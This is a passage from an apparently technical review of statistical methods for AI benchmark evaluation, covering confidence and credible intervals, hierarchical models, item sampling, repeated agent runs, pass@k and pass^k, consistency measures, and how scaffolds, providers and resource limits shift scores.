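A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the success rate before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S successes in N items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). Two successes in 20 items give Beta(3, 19), which has a mean of 13.6%. The middle 95% of this distribution is called a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people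 mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and they repeated this with five random seeds. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives lower coverage on smaller benchmarks, at 77% for ten items and 50% for three. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores many times, also fell short of 95%.

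The size of the shortfall depends on how often models score 0 or 100%. With uniformly distributed success rates, every number of successes from 0 to N is equally likely, so 2/(N + 1) of the simulated benchmarks score 0 or 100% and have an interval of zero width. That is half of the benchmarks with three items, 18% with ten and 2% with 100. At 100 items, these cases account for about three quarters of the 2.5-point shortfall. The choice of method hardly matters for a middling score. For 63 successes in 100, the Wilson interval is 53.2 to 71.8%, nearly the same as the normal one. The objection is strongest for very hard or nearly solved benchmarks, and for any with a few dozen items or fewer.

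Miller's correction for groups also failed on small simulated benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model with the same group structure had the right coverage at every size. However, the test favours the Bayesian methods because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distributions that the Bayesian analysis used as its priors, which guarantees that a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average. They also tried mismatched rates and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its good coverage is more convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which recommends methods for small evaluations, uses a non-Bayesian approach but concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods.

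This is consistent with Miller's theory, which he states for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues give no minimum size at which his formulas are safe, because it depends on the case, and they recommend methods that work at any size.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates several levels at once, such as items within subjects within a benchmark. Estimates at one level then draw on data from the others. Suppose an AI model averages 60% over a benchmark with many subjects, and its true scores on individual subjects have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average. On one subject, with only ten items, it scores 80%. The choice of ten items gives this score a variance of about 240 squared points, compared with 100 for the true differences between subjects. The combined estimate is

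60 + (80 − 60) × 100/(100 + 240) = 66%

This method, called partial pooling, moves the estimate towards the average and cuts its standard error from 15.5 to 8.4 points. If the subject had 200 items, the estimate would be 78%. The interval narrows most where data are scarcest, but this assumes that the subject resembles the others. If the developer had trained the model heavily on that one subject, the pooled estimate of 66% could be far too low and the observed 80% correct. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends this type of model for benchmarks in which some tasks have few questions.

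Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST report numbered AI 800-3, tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI model j an ability aⱼ and each item i a difficulty dᵢ, and relates them to the probability of success pᵢⱼ:

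log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ − dᵢ

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of average difficulty (d = 0), a 50% chance if the item is one unit harder and a 27% chance if it is two units harder. The analyst assumes that item difficulties follow a normal distribution and estimates their spread and the AI models' abilities from the data. Generalized accuracy is the average probability of success over that distribution, which includes items that nobody has written. If the standard deviation of difficulty is 1.5, this AI model has a generalized accuracy of about 68%.

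On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. NIST's intervals were widest with a simple average, narrower when evaluators ran several trials per item and averaged each item's trials first, and narrowest with the mixed model. Simple averaging gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of items.

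The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions. One is that item difficulties are normally distributed, so the interval could be wrong if a benchmark mixed very easy items with nearly impossible ones. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. Testing 22 AI models on the same items is also not a substitute for using more items, because an easy set would raise all 22 scores.

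Difficulty estimates are useful in their own right. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were the hardest for the tested models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

The UK AI Security Institute takes a Bayesian approach. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, argue that Miller's methods require at least 20 to 30 data points per group, while a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Their first worked example covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It has three levels:

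correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] = domainⱼ

domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line models the number of correct answers in domain j (coding or reasoning) as the number of successes in nⱼ tries, each with success probability pⱼ. The second converts that probability to log-odds. The third models the domains as a sample from a population with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which introduces partial pooling. The analyst sets priors for μ and σ, and software draws thousands of plausible parameter values. The reported interval is the narrowest one that contains 95% of the draws.

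The results were 47% for coding (interval 44 to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83 to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues describe conventional error bars as much narrower and therefore overconfident, but they compare a 95% interval with a bar of one standard error. Miller's formula gives 95% intervals of about 44 to 50% and 83 to 85%, so with thousands of answers, the hierarchical model made no real difference to the domain scores.

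The hierarchical model did change the overall score. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because reasoning has five times as many questions as coding, whereas the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores. An evaluator could get a similar figure by averaging those scores, but the hierarchical model also gives an interval for the average. The interval is wide enough to span both domain scores, which is appropriate when only two domains provide evidence about performance across domains in general.

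The prior matters much more when there is little data. In this example the prior for σ favours values of about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, which correspond to differences of only a few percentage points between domains. The actual gap was 37 points, and thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. With 20 answers per domain, the same prior would pull the two estimates most of the way together. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the general charge that priors are subjective by arguing that analysts state their priors openly, so others can criticize those choices. They also recommend checking what results a prior implies before fitting the model.

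Their rule that two AI models perform equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other is unsafe at small sample sizes. The interval for a model tested on ten items is so wide that it could easily contain the narrow interval of a model with a different true score.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods, including hierarchical Bayesian models and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of items. In an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

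Analysts can add levels of sampling beyond benchmark items. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses scenarios, instances and samples to separate differences between tasks from differences between repeated attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the reasoning from items to the tester's choices by treating prompt templates as the sampled units.

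### Are the items a random sample?

All these methods treat items, or groups of items, as random draws from a population. Benchmark developers seldom choose items at random. They write questions, commission them, or collect them where suitable material is easy to find. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python repositories, and there is no list of all software problems to sample from.

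Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when items share sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from each template. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

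Correcting for groups helps only if there are enough of them. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap equivalent of Miller's clustered standard error, raised coverage from 51% to 85%. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same correction gave 53% coverage when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. DROP's 588 passages are enough groups to avoid this problem.

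Qiu proposes using past results to estimate r, the correlation between items from the same source, and then applying the correction derived earlier for correlated values. With m items per source, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by √[1 + (m − 1)r]. Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so with ten per template the multiplier is 2.77, and a hundred such problems give only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The adjustment restored coverage to between 93 and 98% on the sets with few sources. Tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 drawn at random.

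The way testers select items can also introduce bias. When Qiu gave every eligible repository an equal chance of selection, regardless of its size, average scores were 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

Even the amount of random error depends on what counts as the population. In a third test, on 500 competition mathematics problems, Qiu drew sets whose mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied, and the ordinary 95% interval had 58% coverage. When every set had the same mix, coverage was 99%. An interval can therefore be much too narrow or slightly too wide, depending on whether a second benchmark would keep the first one's mix, which benchmark authors seldom specify.

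Miller calls the population of questions hypothetical and does not claim that anyone drew the benchmark's questions from it at random. In practical terms, Anthropic says that if someone wrote a new benchmark with the same distribution of difficulty, the original conclusions should generally hold. On this reading, the population is every question the benchmark's writers might have produced by continuing in the same way. NIST similarly asks evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

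This is a good reply for a limited claim, such as that one model would also beat another on a second benchmark built by the same authors with the same method. It is weaker for the company with new bugs to fix, because those bugs come from a different process. In the five-run example, the interval of 54.4% to 71.6% is a reasonable estimate of performance on further items of the same kind. The model's success rate on the company's code could fall outside that interval, even if the benchmark had many more items from the same sources.

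## The case for repeating every evaluation

An agent that fixes a bug in one run may fail on the same bug in the next, even if nothing about the agent or the task has changed. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators run each agent several times. Repeated runs make the average score more precise and show how consistent the agent is, which matters to anyone who relies on it.

### The experience of reinforcement learning

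Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, faced this problem before language models were common. In that field a run means training a program from scratch, and the random seed affects its starting weights and the actions it tries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if from two different algorithms. This was one of 126 possible splits, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do.

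Henderson and colleagues also criticized papers that averaged fewer than five trials or reported only the best few. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

Four years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that three to ten training runs were still the norm. The main obstacle was compute, since five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 GPU-days. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 games that required less compute, then drew smaller samples from the results. One algorithm, DER, appeared better than another, OTR, although the published scores, from five runs each, had suggested the opposite. The field's usual summary, the median score across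 games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reasonably precise.

Few research groups could do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended two ways to get more information from small samples. These were confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They also released software to calculate both. The confidence intervals were still too narrow with only three runs.

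Evaluators of language models usually repeat the test rather than the training because retesting costs much less. But repeated tests of one trained model can't show whether its score came from the training method or from a lucky training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, found that changing the training seed affected scores more than any change to the data or method. It estimates that confirming a 6.3-point improvement would take about 11 trained models per method, and a 3.2-point improvement about 40.

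### Ten runs of each coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two scaffolds, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. One scaffold, R2E-Gym, had been used to train DeepSWE-preview. The researchers wrote the other, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have trained with it. They ran each of the six model-scaffold pairs ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 120 runs and 60,000 trajectories, each the full record of one attempt at a task.

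| Agent | Mean ± standard deviation, recommended temperature | Mean ± standard deviation, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7% | 16.4 ± 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4% | 22.3 ± 1.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0% | 20.4 ± 1.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5% | 19.2 ± 1.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1% | 63.8 ± 1.6% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5% | 35.4 ± 1.7% |

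Within each set of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points 35% of the time and by at least 3 points 16% of the time. Many published improvements are about this size. Picking the best run is worse, because the best of five would average 1.7 points above the agent's true mean.

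Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation rose in four of the six cases and stayed the same in the other two, though ten runs are too few to establish that temperature 0 increases variation. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores by 11 and 15 points, so an evaluator who chose it to make results more repeatable would have greatly underestimated that model.

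The trajectories separated early. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first differing token was the 5th at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django splits results into pages. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the model planned to "search for" the relevant code in one and to "check" it in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

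Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that longer tasks will produce more variable results because early differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Nearly all pairs of runs diverged early, including pairs with the same outcome, so early divergence alone doesn't explain why some tasks are solved in one run and failed in the next.

### How many runs a comparison needs

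Suppose an evaluator runs each of two agents n times, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ for both. The difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a 5% false-positive rate, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference Δ must be a further 0.84 standard errors above it:

Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

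Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × (2.80σ/Δ)² = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent (15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8, rounded up), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 (15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, rounded up). The table also gives the counts for the smallest and largest standard deviations observed.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
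|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. If σ has to be estimated from the same runs, the t distribution raises the counts of 9 and 36 by about one each. The smallest counts depend most on this assumption, because a single run gives no estimate of σ. Even a moderate number of runs leaves σ uncertain. Roig (2025), of Kamiwaza AI, ran most models eight times for *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* and put the relative standard error of the standard deviation at about 27%. Because n is proportional to σ², underestimating or overestimating σ by that much would change the count of 36 runs to 19 or 58, respectively.

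These run counts require a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues' 80 runs on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU-hours, or about 44 per run. At that rate, detecting a one-point difference between two such agents, with 36 runs each, would take about 3,200 GPU-hours.

The calculation supports repeating close comparisons more than repeating every evaluation. One run per agent is enough to detect a 10-point difference if σ is known to be small. Some benchmarks are also very stable. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, gave eight models 20 randomly generated test sets. About 95% of the variance in accuracy was between models and test conditions, and about 5% came from which test set was drawn. Large differences between the models would raise the 95% figure, so it is weaker evidence about closely matched models.

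### Any success and every success

An average of 34% could come from an agent that always solves the same third of the tasks, or from one that has a one-in-three chance on every task. Two further measures separate these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. With N tasks, m attempts at each and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimates are

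pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula is 1 minus the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes.

For example, if an agent solves a task in seven of ten attempts, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only successes, so the task's pass^5 is 8.3%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because with only three failures every set of five includes a success. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 16.8%. That shortcut overestimates on average, because chance errors in the success rate raise its fifth power more than they lower it.

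At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five and 15.5% on all five. The table compares this with two hypothetical agents that have the same average solve rate.

| Agent | All five attempts succeed | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result on a task every time | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
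| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Same chance of success on every task | 0.5% | 34.4% | 87.9% |

The real agent lies between the two extremes. It would both succeed and fail in five attempts on 37.4% of the tasks (52.9 − 15.5), or about 187 of the 500.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. The two measures describe different ways of using an agent. Pass@5 is relevant if the user can try five times and can reliably recognize a correct answer, for example with a complete set of software tests. Pass^5 is relevant if the agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time and nobody checks the result. Neither measure is a limit on what a single run might score. The agent's ten runs scored between 31.6 and 37.0%, since lucky and unlucky results on 500 tasks largely cancel.

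The gaps also depend on the scaffold. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on one attempt, 76.2% on at least one of five, and 49.1% on all five. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, allowing five attempts instead of one raised Devstral-2's success rate by 24.9 points, about twice the gain with nano-agent.

### Consistency as a property of the system

Repeating an evaluation makes the average score more precise without making the agent more consistent. Even after a thousand runs, DeepSWE-preview would solve only about 15% of tasks five times in a row. Some of the inconsistency comes from the servers that run a model, but users experience it whatever the cause.

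*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. NIST's draft guidance treated the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment compares two agents with equal accuracy, one that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to give to a person, but users of the second can't.

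The underlying study is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure outcome consistency as

(1/N) Σᵢ (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

where p̂ᵢ is the observed success rate on task i. A task contributes 1 if every attempt has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half of them succeed. Four successes in five attempts contribute 0.36. With few attempts the measure is too generous. An agent that succeeds on each task with probability 0.5 would score 0.2 on average with five attempts, although its true consistency is zero.

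One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five attempts per task. It used GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and 26 tasks are too few to rule out modest progress.

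Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. A simpler possible explanation is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score for failing every time, so a weak model can appear consistent because it rarely succeeds.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use a different measure, the intraclass correlation:

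intraclass correlation = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

An intraclass correlation near 1 means that results depend almost entirely on the question, while a value near 0 means that they depend almost entirely on chance. The researchers ran each GAIA question 64 times and did the same for 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires finding and combining information from several documents. On the hardest level of GAIA, the intraclass correlation was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, both with web search. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate.

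GPT-5's results on a typical question varied more than GPT-4o's, with a within-item variance of about 0.094 compared with 0.044. Even so, GPT-5 had a higher intraclass correlation, because its success rate differed much more from question to question. The table shows both measures and pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and variances.

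| System with web search | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Outcome consistency | Pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2% |
| GPT-5, GAIA Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 35% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 57% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 68% |

GPT-4o's high outcome consistency on GAIA comes from failing nearly every time. On FRAMES, GPT-5 is less consistent by both measures but more likely to answer correctly twice in a row. For a user who needs correct answers, pass^k is the most informative of the three measures because consistent failure does not raise it.

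Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question on easier tasks and at least 32 on hard ones, because their estimates had stabilized at those counts. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the intraclass correlation fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. Most of that fall comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the question averages as the between-question variance. With few attempts, those averages include a lot of chance variation. A standard correction subtracts it, so evaluators who use the correction may need fewer attempts.

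### Small mathematics benchmarks

Run-to-run variation is larger when a benchmark has few items. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models with 20 seeds each on this and two other mathematics benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure can't be right for independent attempts at 30 problems, where the maximum is 9.1. Their main results table, based on ten seeds for the smallest benchmarks, has no standard deviation above 9. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a widely used model, the standard deviation was 4.8 points on the 2024 exam and 0.3 on a benchmark with 500 problems.

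In their survey of reasoning models, the number of attempts behind a score on the 2024 exam ranged from 1 to 64. They recommend at least ten for small benchmarks. By the formula above, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, ten runs can detect a difference of about 6 points, but detecting a difference of 2 points would take 91 runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that two sets of five runs on the 2025 exam can lead to different conclusions. At the same standard deviation, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard deviation of 3 points.

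Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce some published gains when they repeated the tests. The OpenRS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks after further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Over ten runs on the AIME 2024 exam, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original model, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

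### When the items change

Repeated runs measure accuracy only on the benchmark's own items, so even a well-confirmed lead may disappear on new ones. This happened to LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. Over ten runs on the 2024 exam, LIMR averaged 30.7% and the original model 20.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, counting only variation between runs, is about 6.7 to 13.3 points. On the 2025 exam, LIMR averaged 7.8% and the original 8.7%.

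Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning that the training improved performance on familiar problems more than it improved mathematical ability. The 2025 exam was also harder for both models, which could have hidden some of the gain. But another model of similar size, s1.1, still improved on that exam after training on worked solutions, scoring 21.0% compared with 7.3% for the model it was trained from.

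More attempts per question can't make up for too few questions. Even with 64 attempts per question, GPT-5's 95% interval on GAIA's hardest level was 28.1 to 60.4%, because that level has only 26 questions.

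## The case for varying the setup and the evaluators

Repeated runs hold the setup constant, so they can't show how much it affects the score. Some evaluators argue that the tester's choices cause the largest differences between published scores, and that the only way to measure the effect of those choices is to change them. The same argument applies to the people and models that grade answers, and to the team that runs the evaluation.

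### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* goes through the choices behind a benchmark score. Evaluators have to make these choices even for GPQA-Diamond, a fixed set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Four popular programs for running it word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74 and 80%.

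This experiment provides no evidence that prompts or temperatures matter on GPQA-Diamond. The six points amount to only 12 questions on this benchmark, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the testers changed nothing. Epoch AI interprets the result more carefully than The Decoder's news report on the analysis, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which presents the six points as an effect of the configuration.

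The evidence on agents is much stronger. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, when Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, its best and worst runs never differed by more than 6 points.

Their experiment also shows that a scaffold can help one model and harm another. Qwen3-32B did better with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent, while Devstral-2 did much worse. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent but by only half a point with R2E-Gym. Evaluators therefore can't compare models safely just by giving them all the same scaffold, because a scaffold can change some models' scores more than others'.

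Open models add another choice, the provider, because many companies host them and sell access. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. The Decoder describes the chart for GLM-4.6 across 15 providers, in which the model scored around 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst ones.

Much of that gap comes from missing or incomplete answers. Some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, some returned empty or truncated text, and some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then scored it as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model that gets 80% of questions right would score 40% if half its answers were lost. For its regular published results, Epoch AI removes such errors before reporting a score, except in extreme cases.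 The 40-point gap is a fair measure of the providers' reliability but greatly overstates how much careful evaluations disagree.

Providers had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for outside evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it comes out. The software that connects the evaluator to the provider can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

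### Memory and token limits

Anthropic measured the effect of computing resources by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances exactly, and the most generous had no limits.

| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strictest setting |
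|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within random variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising them further increased the success rate by almost 4 points but reduced errors by only 1.6 points, because the agent was now solving tasks by methods that need a lot of memory.

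The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that readers should distrust leads under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Terminal-Bench's developers used the same approach to set resource limits for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing a level that did not affect the scores.

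Many smaller choices seem to make little difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. In one part, the testers gave two open models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each of 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks. They varied the temperature, the prompt, the tools and the number of tokens the agent could use, then analysed the results with HiBayES.

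Neither rewording the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. Higher temperatures reduced the success rate of only one model, which is Model E in the report's analysis but Model F in its summary of findings.

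These results are compatible with the large scaffold effects because the changes were modest. An agent without its Python tool could still use the command line for much of the same work. The testers also tried only two alternative prompts and two alternative sets of tools, and their intervals were wide.

### Faults and legitimate choices

The range of results across setups can reflect both faults and legitimate choices. A fault prevents the evaluation from measuring what the evaluator intended, and the remedy is to fix it and rerun the affected items. A legitimate choice is one that competent evaluators could reasonably make differently. Debugging doesn't remove its effect, so the spread it causes belongs in the report.

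| Source of the difference | Kind | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider returns empty or truncated answers | Fault | Retry or change provider |
| Scoring program overlooks correct answers | Fault | Fix the program and score again |
| Task refers to a file that does not exist | Fault | Correct the task or exclude it |
| Scaffold, prompt or temperature | Choice | Report the score for each setting tested |
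| Generous or tight memory and token limits | Choice | Report the score for each limit tested |

Faults can affect a large share of results. In the hacking challenges, a keyword search found signs of environment errors in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger agent could have worked around many of the errors, so the percentages don't show how much scores would rise if the errors were fixed.

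Faults can also raise a score. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's complete history, including later changes, so the model could look up the solutions.

As with a memory limit, whether something is a fault may depend on the purpose of the test. Truncated answers are a fault if the evaluator wants to know what GLM-4.6 can do, but a company about to buy access from that provider should count them, because its own requests will fail in the same way. Anthropic's experiment suggests a practical way to set memory limits, which is to raise the limit until crashes become rare and stop before the success rate rises by more than random variation would explain.

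### What a weak setup can show

One objection to averaging over setups is that a score from a poor setup is weak evidence of what the model can do. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, but the lower score shows only that the model works badly with R2E-Gym, which is no reason to doubt the higher one. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack wants to know what it can do with good tools, since an attacker would not choose bad ones.

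One reply is to treat the best result as a lower bound. If a model's capability means its success rate in the best possible setup, then

capability ≥ highest true success rate among the setups tested

A weak setup makes a lower bound on a model's ability less informative, but not false. Trying more setups can raise the bound but never lower it. A low score in every setup tried doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability, because a better setup may exist.

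The inequality concerns true success rates, and the highest observed score tends to overstate the true rate, as the best of several runs does. An evaluator can remove this bias by running the winning setup again and reporting only the new runs. If the evaluator tuned the scaffold on the benchmark's own items, the new runs must also use new items. A score gives no bound if the agent achieved it by finding the answers instead of solving the items.

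Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, partly because customizing the scaffold for each model could tune it to the benchmark. For assessing the most that current systems can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code. But a comparison between models can depend on which standard scaffold is used. One would make Devstral-2 look far ahead of DeepSWE-preview, while another would make the two look equal. A comparison is more convincing if the lead holds with two or three scaffolds. A company that has already chosen its scaffold needs only the scores for that one.

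### How many raters an item needs

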